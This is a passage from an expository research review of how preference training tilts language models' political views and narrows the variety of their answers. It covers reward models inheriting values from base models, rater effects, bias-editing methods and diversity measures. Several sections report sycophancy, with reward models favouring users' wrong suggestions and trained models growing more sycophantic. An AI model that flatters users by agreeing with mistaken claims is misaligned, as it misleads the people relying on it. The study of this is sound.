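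Judges can do better when the task is more specific. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 as judges to look for biased treatment of countries in answers about international conflicts. They compared pairs of responses and rated five kinds of bias from 0 to 3. Hiding the countries' names changed either judge's ratings only slightly, which suggests that sympathy for particular countries was not driving them. Both judges ranked the tested models consistently, and Claude's ratings agreed reasonably well with those of two people who assessed 50 of the pairs. Noticing that two countries were treated differently is probably easier than deciding where the political centre lies.

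### Is a lean a bias if the evidence supports it?

Part of the lean that Fulay and colleagues measured could come from reward models scoring accurate statements higher, because TwinViews matches its statements by topic, style and length, but not by how well the evidence supports them. A reward model that scores an accurate statement about climate change above a false one is not biased relative to the evidence, even if the public is divided.

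In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that developers should therefore expect the lean and not try to remove it. Some companies disagree. Meta, for example, has said that leading models have historically leaned left and that it wants its Llama models to be able to present both sides of a contentious issue.

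Hagendorff argues that an honest model follows the best available evidence, and that people on the far right more often reject that evidence on climate change and vaccines. A model that gave both sides equal weight on these questions would look neutral but mislead its users. Hagendorff also argues that rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion reflect a concern for avoiding harm and for fairness, which liberals emphasise. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out. Hagendorff adds that studies have linked left-leaning people with openness and reflective thinking, and left-led governments with lower inequality and better public health.

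The point about honesty is strong on factual questions. But on questions of value, such as how much inequality is acceptable, a model can be honest while taking either side. The findings about governments don't help settle these questions, because lower inequality counts in favour of a government only for someone who already values it, and a good record on public health would not make a government's views on gun control correct.

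Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues, and suggests that their truth-trained models leaned left because they reflected the scientific consensus on issues like climate change and public health. Fulay and colleagues did not establish this, and their results by topic fit it poorly. If scientific consensus were the main cause, climate change should show one of the strongest left leans. But in the right-hand column of the table, the left lean on labour unions is more than three times as large as on climate change, and the models leaned right on the death penalty and very slightly right on healthcare.

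The argument about harm depends on which harms count. Opponents of abortion point to harm to the fetus, and supporters of abortion rights to harm to the woman. Supporters of the death penalty cite future victims, and its opponents cite the execution of innocent people. An instruction to avoid harm does not favour either side until someone decides how to weigh these harms. Leaving loyalty and authority out of developers' guidelines is also a decision, as Hagendorff says. A developer could add them and still have the model refuse to help with violence or fraud. The lean would then depend on the guidelines a developer wrote and would not be inevitable.

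Hagendorff also assumes that the lean appears mainly after pretraining, when developers train models to be harmless and honest. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations for the United States already leaned left, though generally less than those of chatbots. This suggests that some of the lean was there before that training. The evidence is weaker than human ratings would be, because a language model classified the recommendations, and the judges in *PoliticsBench* placed even a balanced text left of centre.

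Gaebler and colleagues ran the most direct test, varying the rewards for political argument and for helpfulness in the same experiment. Harmfulness stayed fairly stable when their models moved from liberal to conservative answers. It should have clearly risen if harmlessness required a left lean. Increasing the reward for helpfulness made the models comply more fully with harmful requests and made some of them more liberal, the opposite of what Hagendorff's argument implies.

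In this experiment, an answer was harmful if it enabled someone to cause harm. Hagendorff's broader idea of harm includes exclusionary content, so a defender of the argument could reply that the conservative answers were more harmful in that sense. But if an answer counts as harmful because of its political position, harmlessness leans left by definition. Someone who rejects that definition could still want a model that refuses to help people hurt each other, and this experiment suggests that such a model could lean left or right.

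## Can the tilt be separated from the training objective?

The training objective has no term for any particular view. It can turn one view's small lead into a large one, but which view leads depends on the base model, the raters and the reward model. Separating the tilt from the objective can therefore mean three things. Researchers might trace the tilt to one part of the process by changing that part and holding the rest fixed. They might produce the tilt without any training, by choosing among a model's answers. Or developers might remove the tilt but keep the quality improvements from preference training.

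### The pretrained model

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the starting model's values persist through this training. They compared ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question with a one-word answer and had it score every item in its vocabulary as a reply.

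Some of the same researchers had earlier tried the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues measured this more systematically using lists of words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers achieving one's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompts asked for the best, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts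 asked for the worst. If the models had simply scored familiar words higher, the same words would have ranked high both times.

The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The two families' values differed in degree but were not opposite. On average, Gemma's ten highest-scoring words included 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Results for a second list, of moral terms, were less clear. The gaps for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst, which looks more like familiarity with the words than a difference in values.

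Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. They then varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 using a second dataset. More data shrank the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

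Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after training on 100,000 comparisons. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That pair's developers used a technique that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

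The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did. Christian and colleagues also used the formula behind DPO to work out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. For each word, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's. They weighted it by the average of the two probabilities so that words neither model would use didn't dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

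This is strong evidence that part of a reward model's tilt comes from its base model, because the raters' choices were identical. It is weaker evidence about contested questions, since scoring "freedom" highly as a one-word answer is different from favouring a position on gun control. The experiments do not show that the left lean Fulay and colleagues measured arose in the same way. They do show that a base model can influence the result through the reward scores as well as through the KL penalty, so changing the penalty would not remove all of its influence.

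### The raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied whose ratings a model learned from. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts related to gender. A language model without safety training produced the answers, and participants used five-point scales to rate their toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

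By the study's estimates, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. Raters within the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Each group's agreement score was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

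Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately. They used equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and White participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than Black participants' ratings. Women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's. They describe these gaps as roughly three to five percentage points. Training on a group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on its emotional-awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity.

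The experiment shows that changing the raters changes the model, but it can't show which group's model is more emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, the groups disagree about what counts as emotional awareness. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to liberals' than to conservatives', it will score the liberals' model higher.

How the ratings were processed mattered more than who gave them. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while taking the majority rating for each answer reduced it by only 0.158. That difference is more than twice the difference between using women's ratings and using men's. Keeping every rating leaves more training data, which could explain part of the difference. But averaging the ratings leaves one label per answer, just as taking the majority does, and it reduced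 toxicity by 0.229. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, but the rounded average is 2, so the dissenter still has some influence.

The training method also mattered. When Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020 on a dataset of the same size. The algorithm can therefore affect how much of the raters' preference the model learns.

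Raters' opinions might also reach a model through conversations unrelated to those opinions. To test this, researchers used DPO to train four versions of a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 choices that people from one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico) made in conversations on neutral subjects. They then compared each version's answers to survey questions with public opinion in the four countries. No version was reliably closer to its own raters' country, and all four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican. The model was small and the choices were few, so this result doesn't rule out transfer in larger systems. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that an AI judge's preference for an animal could reach a model trained with the judge's scores for meaningless text, but the effects were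 small and were established in only 17 of 48 settings.

### A taste for familiar text

Raters may also favour a common view without caring about the view itself. "Typicality bias" is a tendency to prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) credits the term to 2025 work that partly attributed the narrowing of models' outputs to this bias in human preference data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly describes the loss of variety as a problem with the data, not purely with the algorithm.

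The formula for the best possible trained model shows what such a taste would do. Suppose that familiar text is text the base model finds probable, and that raters' taste for it adds c × log(base probability) to an output's score. For two answers that are otherwise equally good, the formula then gives

odds after training = (base model's odds)^(1 + c/β)

When c = 0, training leaves the odds unchanged. When c = 0.1 and β = 0.1, training squares the odds, so a 60/40 split between two answers becomes 69/31 and a 90/10 split becomes 99/1. The more common answer gains even though no rater prefers the view it argues for. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) makes the effect stronger.

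Raters' taste for the familiar is hard to distinguish from a preference for quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so a rater who rejects unfamiliar answers may be rejecting them because they are bad. An experiment to separate the two would need raters to compare familiar and unfamiliar answers of equal quality. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that fine-tuning on example answers preserves variety while DPO reduces it. This places the loss in preference training, but the training objective itself tends to concentrate on the highest-scoring answers, which would reduce variety even if raters had no taste for the familiar.

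Training can change how a model writes more than it changes how the model judges writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing by others.

### Selection without training

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so it directly tests whether a tilt needs training. Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers. A final step, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. *BiasReducer* edits only these weights. It drew a fixed pool of candidates for each prompt from two small language models, then had the original and edited reward heads choose from that pool. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the edited head's choices to be less needlessly wordy and of comparable quality.

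The prompts, language models and candidate outputs were the same, so only the scores could have caused the difference. The experiment tested style, not opinion. Shapira and colleagues came closer to testing views with a best-of-N test, in which selection made answers more sycophantic wherever agreement scored higher.

Selection can tilt answers only up to a limit, which training does not have. If a view appears in 1% of the base model's answers, best-of-16 can raise its share to at most about 15%, the chance that at least one of the 16 candidates expresses it. A tilt from selection is also easy to reverse. If a service changes the score or stops using it, that tilt is gone from the next answer, whereas a model trained on the score keeps the tilt until someone trains it again.

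### The smallest correction

If developers can identify a trait in an output, they can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest deduction that stops training from making a trait more common than it was in the base model. With g equal to 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the others, as before, the corrected score is

r(x,y) − λ × g(x,y), with λ = max(0, β × log(m₁/m₀))

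Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs that have the trait, and m₀ is the same average over those that don't. Without the deduction, training would multiply the trait's odds by m₁/m₀, and the deduction exactly cancels this factor. If training would not have raised the odds even without the deduction, λ is zero.

"Smallest" means that the resulting model is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced. The divergence has two parts. One depends on the trait's overall share of outputs, and the other on the relative probabilities of outputs within each group, those with the trait and those without it. Deducting the same number of points from every output with the trait keeps the second part at zero, because the relative probabilities within each group don't change. The first part is smallest when the share falls just far enough to meet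 the limit. The corrected model still prefers the clearer and better-organised arguments on each side.

In the earlier example where view A's scores run evenly from 0.2 to 1.2 and view B's from 0 to 1, λ is 0.2 whatever the value of β. Deducting it makes the two sets of scores identical, so it also removes the tilt from best-of-N. In most cases, though, the deduction depends on β, and one calculated for training may not work for best-of-N. In the example where view A always scores 1, while view B scores 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise, view A gains from training when β = 2 and needs a deduction of 0.40. When β = 0.5, view B gains and needs a deduction of 0.86. Even after that deduction, best-of-64 would almost always return view B, because its best answers would score 2.14, compared with view A's 1.

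Shapira and colleagues prove this result but do not test the correction by training a model. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single deduction for all prompts, which holds the trait steady only on average. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

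Deducting reward for a trait works only if a detector can tell which outputs have it. This is difficult because a writer can convey a stance by choosing which facts to mention, and Shapira and colleagues note that it is hard to tell neutrality from soft endorsement. The model would also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector recognised only explicit statements such as "sixteen-year-olds should vote", the model could avoid the deduction by making the same case through examples and omissions.

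### Editing a finished reward model

Another approach removes a trait from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked. To find the direction that represents length, they took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions. They averaged the representations of the long answers, subtracted the average for the short ones and scaled the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h represents a new answer, the edited representation is

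h − (p · h) p

The reward head then scores what remains, which has no component along p.

The edit reduced the bias towards long answers. In an older reward model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general test, although Fein and colleagues had found the direction using only mathematics problems. When the five reward models chose among 64 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar edits reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty and, for some models, a bias towards options in particular positions. Removing the three biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward model quality, only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

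The edit failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favoured it in about 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The researchers conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the reward model. They also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant to this kind of edit.

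*BiasReducer* had more success, perhaps because it looks for the part of the reward head that depends on each trait and limits how much an edit may reduce accuracy. It also chooses which traits to edit for each new dataset. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests designed to expose superficial biases. The 18-point gain came on a test where style and quality conflict, and average accuracy there still reached only 51%.

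The researchers then used GRPO to train two language models, with either the original or the edited version of one reward model. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's average ratings and the average length of the answers.

| Language model | Reward model used | Quality (1–10) | Needless wordiness | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
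| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both language models became wordier and more sycophantic when trained with the original reward model. With the edited one, quality was as good or better, and the models became less sycophantic than they were before training. So for these traits, a developer can remove much of the tilt and keep the objective. The sycophancy result does not contradict Fein and colleagues, because these ratings don't show whether the models also agreed less often with users who were right.

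### Why a view is harder to remove than length

Length is easier to isolate than viewpoint. A program can measure an answer's length without judging whether the answer is right, and an editor can lengthen it without changing its claims, so researchers can make pairs that differ in little besides length. Turning an argument for a higher minimum wage into one against it means changing the claims and evidence, and often the tone. Any direction calculated from such pairs will reflect all of these changes.

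Removing the direction for a political view from a reward model can also make the model worse at recognising true statements. Suppose a reward model rewards only accuracy, but the directions for accuracy and for a left-leaning view overlap, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The model will appear to favour the left even though it has no political preference. Removing the direction for the view eliminates that appearance but also cuts the model's response to accuracy by 0.6², or 36%.

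Someone also has to decide what an unbiased score would be. For length, Fein and colleagues could use correctness as the standard, since extra words should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Even so, several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, penalised long answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

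Correctness provides no such standard for a view on a question of value. In the invented figures for votes at sixteen, 60% of the base model's answers were in favour, compared with 40% of the trained model's answers, 40% of the raters and 50% of the public. With β = 0.1, deducting 0.08 points from every answer against the change would restore the base model's split. Deducting 0.04 would match the public, and matching the raters would need no deduction. The mathematics gives the size of each deduction but doesn't determine which one to use.

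Deducting the same amount on every topic would also create new tilts. Taking 0.5 points off the score of every left-leaning statement would leave the reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested still leaning left by 0.87 points on climate change, but would increase their lean to the right on taxation from 0.13 points to 0.63.

A developer could still offset an unwanted political tilt by changing the weights in the score, as Gaebler and colleagues did, but would have to decide how much to correct on each topic.

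## How is diversity of views measured, and how much does preference training remove?

To measure how much preference training narrows the views in a model's answers, researchers need a rule for when two answers count as different, and the common rules give very different results for the same text. Suppose a model answers the voting-age question five times:

- Yes, because workers who pay tax deserve a vote.
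- Lowering it would build civic habits early.
- Definitely: climate policy shapes teenagers' futures.
- I'd support that; schools already teach politics.
- Sixteen is old enough to choose leaders.

The five answers repeat none of their 36 words, so they get the highest possible score for variety of wording, even though all of them support the change.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the five answers |
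|---|---|---|
| Variety of words | Distinct words or short sequences of words | The maximum (36 of 36 words) |
| Distance between meanings | How far apart the answers are in content | Some distance (one topic, five reasons) |
| Distinct answers | Answers that would add something for a reader of the others | Up to 5 |
| Entropy over stances | How evenly the answers divide between positions | 0 |
| Distance from a survey | Gap between the answers' positions and the public's | 50 points, if the public splits 50/50 |
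| Coverage | Share of the reasonable views that appear | 1 of 3 (for, against, undecided) |

Measures based on words can also understate the diversity of views. "Sixteen-year-olds should vote" and "Sixteen-year-olds should not vote" take opposite sides but differ by a single word.

Researchers compare the meanings of answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists as vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction. A common diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. This score depends on topic, tone and length as well as stance. A related measure uses a classifier to check whether sentences from one answer contradict or follow from sentences in another. This comes closer to measuring stance, but two answers on the same side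 can still contradict each other about a date or a statistic.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers. Two answers are distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as distinct. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79 of the other 100. By this rule, all five answers about the voting age could be distinct, since each gives a new reason.

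The remaining measures need a label for the position each answer takes. Entropy is highest when all positions are equally common. The survey comparison, which Elle used for reward models, combines narrowing and tilt in one score. Suppose 60% of the public supports lowering the voting age to sixteen. A model that supports the change in every answer and a model that supports it in 20% of its answers both have an alignment of 0.6 with the public, although only the first has lost a view altogether.

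Coverage depends on who writes the list of reasonable views. Unlike entropy, coverage can reach its maximum with a single answer that sets out every view on the list.

### One prompt, many prompts, many companies

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes variety among answers to the same prompt from variety across many prompts, calculated from one answer to each. Variety across prompts is a poor measure of diversity of views. A model that always supports votes at sixteen and a higher minimum wage would look varied because its answers on the two topics use different words and ideas, even though it expresses only one view on each.

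Diversity can also be measured across several companies' models. If one chatbot always supports lowering the voting age to 16 and another always opposes it, their pooled answers split 50/50, but someone who uses only one of them sees only one side. If each chatbot supports the change half the time, the pooled split is the same, but anyone who asks repeatedly can see both sides. If every company's model takes the same side, users won't see the other side by switching chatbots.

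### The studies of 2023

Kirk and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained to summarise Reddit posts or follow instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in wording and meaning, and how much they contradicted each other. After RLHF, answers to the same prompt varied substantially less than those from the model fine-tuned only on example answers. Answers to different prompts also varied less on some of the measures.

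RLHF started from that fine-tuned model, so this loss arose in the reinforcement learning stage. But the RLHF models also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The researchers did not record which views the answers expressed.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) measured the views expressed by nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. It compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the share of Americans who chose it. Models trained on human feedback generally matched the public less well than base models did, and their answers shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, assigned a probability of more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden.

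The figures by ideology show both narrowing and tilt. OpenAI's base model davinci had an alignment of 0.772 with very conservative respondents and 0.768 with very liberal ones. For text-davinci-003, the figures were 0.661 and 0.711. Alignment fell with both groups, as one would expect if the model concentrated on a single answer to each question while members of each group disagreed. It fell about twice as far with the very conservative group, which is a tilt. The companies had not fully described how they trained these models, so Santurkar and colleagues could not trace the change to a particular stage.

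### Tracing the loss through training

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, publish a copy after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared these copies on 15 tasks, using 16 answers per prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning, measured by embedding distance, each stage removed or restored.

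| Version | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss of variety in the Instruct version but only about 6% in the Think version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. All the example answers for Think came from two other language models, and fine-tuning on those answers left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, regained some variety from a broader set of examples, and then lost much of it to DPO.

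The reinforcement learning stage in Think and Instruct rewarded answers that a program could verify, so its small effect is weak evidence about RLHF. RL-Zero, which skipped the earlier stages, kept most of its variety, but its answers were worse. Its variants solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning sometimes moved in opposite directions. On creative-writing prompts, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

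The experiment closest to a test of views used prompts from PRISM, the international dataset that Elle also used. On these prompts, Think lost 78% of its variety of meaning, more than on most tasks. Its answers to the same prompt still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, but the Instruct version's answers no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions came from different stances or from incoherence, and they acknowledge that their measures don't show which perspectives disappeared.

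*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-16 selection with DPO and three other training methods, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The methods had similar diversity when measures of wording, meaning and logical relation were averaged, but they differed on the embedding-based measure of meaning when it was taken separately. The Olmo stories illustrate the risk of such averages, since more varied wording can hide less varied meaning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on examples and on rewards also affects the variety of next-word predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs.

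Entropy over stances measures diversity more directly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) paired 20 of the Pew-based questions with five personas each (short descriptions of a respondent) and ran each of the 100 combinations 50 times. In 57 combinations, all 50 answers were the same. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum.

Some consistency is reasonable because a persona may imply a firm opinion, but people who fit the same description often disagree. The models also had trouble varying their answers when asked to. In one test, the request was for one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, but all 200 responses gave the first. These figures come from finished models, so they don't show which stage of training removed the variation.

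### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Most finished models repeat answers when given the same prompt several times. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt from 20 models and found that most leading models gave fewer than three distinct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models usually gave more distinct answers than larger ones in the same family. For example, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 5.66, while the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 3.03.

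Eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same university. The prompts included subjective questions, such as which car to buy, but the study counted distinct answers rather than political or moral positions.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, extended the comparison to models from different companies. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations. Answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated prompts had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

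Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would look similar next to answers to unrelated prompts even if they expressed different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' runs, which used a sampling method intended to increase variety, about 61% of all same-prompt pairs had exceeded 0.8.

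So the models converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. Jiang and colleagues now describe that comparison as a reference for the scale of similarity, not a matched baseline.

The best-known example in the study is the prompt for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 90% of the original answers and in 80% of answers from 15 other models. They note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the concentration might match human habits. Neither study has a usable human sample to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small one but did not use it, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

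Neither study measured views or traced the similarity to a stage of training. For example, an embedding similarity of 0.8 between answers about the voting age from two companies' models would not show whether the answers took the same position.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores tracked the ratings less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that divided the raters. This is partly because there is little for a score to track when average ratings barely differ. It still matters for selection, because when people like two answers equally, best-of-N chooses between them using a score difference that doesn't reflect the raters' preferences.

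### Candidates compared with what people want

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the raters' choices can't show which of them would have preferred a religious one.

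To find out how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice, participants chose among four answers. The researchers had prepared three of these, one for each end of a scale of values and one balanced answer. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. They used two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o classified the values their answers expressed. It classified the prepared answers correctly 80–91% of the time.

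People's preferences were spread widely over both scales in every country, while the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had preferences at least as secular and self-expressive as the models' lowest scores. The comparison isn't quite even, because people chose among answers written to differ, while the models answered without that constraint. The main analysis also excludes cases where people chose the Llama answer, which may exaggerate the gap.

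The results for sets of candidate answers are more directly relevant to selection. When a model produced four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of sets, on average, and survival values in 30%. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably increase these figures. But when the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. So the models could express these values but rarely did by default.

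Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested whether a narrow range of candidate responses affects what a model can learn. They tried to steer models towards each end of the two scales using four methods, including DPO and GRPO. All four worked poorly when the training data consisted of ordinary candidates, even when these came from 21 different models. They worked better when one model had written the candidates to differ from each other. A narrow range of candidates can therefore keep a view out of the preference data before any rater has rejected it.

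The researchers used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. Their study measured values rather than wording, but it tested finished models, so it can't show how much of the gap came from preference training.

### Putting the missing answers back

Developers can also reward variety when they choose training pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO) sets a quality threshold, then pairs the most unusual answer above it, as the preferred one, with the least unusual answer below it, as the rejected one. In the paper's tests, this made stories 81% more varied and outputs in structured tasks up to 45.6% more varied, at similar quality. But DivPO can only choose from the candidate answers it is given, and a trained model may no longer produce the answers that training suppressed.

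ReDiPO, the method in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026), therefore draws 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the finished one. The finished model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe and low-scoring candidates. ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks the one less like the other candidates as preferred. Ordinary DPO then trains the finished model on these pairs.

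The table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts. The last three columns start from the finished model.

| Model | Base | Finished | Ordinary DPO added | DivPO added | ReDiPO added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

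ReDiPO increased the number of distinct answers by 134%, 33% and 44% in the three models, restoring between 55% and 72% of what the finished models had lost. DivPO changed the number by 0%, −6% and −4%. All three ReDiPO models complied with fewer harmful requests, and most quality scores did not fall much. The clearest decline was in Llama's success rate at following instructions that a program can check, which fell from 74% to 68%.

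The finished models had already been through several stages of training, so the drop from the base column can't be attributed to any one stage. Adding ordinary DPO gives a cleaner comparison. It clearly reduced variety in Llama, made no difference in Qwen, and had an effect in OLMo too small to distinguish from chance. ReDiPO uses the same DPO objective but increased variety in all three models, so whether DPO narrows a model's answers depends heavily on which answers are marked as preferred in the training pairs.

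Samuel and colleagues counted distinct answers, not distinct views, and trained mainly on prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. Their rewriting step could also cause problems on contested topics, because rewrites must preserve an answer's topic but not its stance. In a check of 30 rewrites per model, 70% to 93% kept the topic at least partly. An argument against votes at sixteen could be rewritten as a balanced discussion of the voting age and still pass that check.

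### Poor answers and long answers

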